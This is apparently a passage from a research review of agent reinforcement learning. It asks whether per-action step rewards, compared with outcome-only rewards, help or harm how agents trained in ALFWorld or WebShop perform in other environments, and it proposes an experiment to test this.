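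Much of the evidence for per-action rewards comes from ALFWorld, which ranked last or joint last among training environments at preserving performance on other tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that training harms performance on other tasks less when the environment has more information to read and requires longer plans. To test part of this explanation, they added irrelevant details to the observations during training. The ALFWorld-trained agent's success rate in WebShop rose from 15.2% to 23.8%, still well below the 34.4% of the model before training.

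Other work shows that training in one environment can help in another. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), a model trained on a version of the grid game FrozenLake also improved somewhat in two environments it had not trained on. *SEAL* (2026) trained models on one tool-calling benchmark and tested them on two others with different tools. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised average scores on those two by about one point, and SEAL's gains were 2.2 to 4.3 times as large. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 16.67% to 26.32% on retail customer-service tasks. But SEAL changes the learning environment along with the agent, and each figure comes from one run, so the gains cannot be credited to a particular kind of reward.

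We found no study that trains agents with per-action rewards in one environment, tests them in a different one and compares them with agents trained on the outcome alone. The result is hard to predict because step scores could teach habits useful anywhere, such as not repeating an action that had no effect, but could also make an agent follow the rules of one environment too closely. For example, DM-PRM's ALFWorld question rewards going to places the agent has not searched, and an agent with that habit might keep browsing in a shop when it should buy.

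Fan and colleagues could run a first version of this experiment with agents they have already trained. They trained the same original model in ALFWorld and in WebShop, with and without step scores, so they would only need to test each agent in the other environment. The original model rarely succeeds in either environment, so this test could detect improvement but not much forgetting. Starting with a stronger model, like the one Liu and colleagues used, would make both easier to detect. The comparison should also include checkpoints with equal success in the training environment. Otherwise, a difference in the other environment might only mean that the agent with step scores had learned more by the time training stopped.
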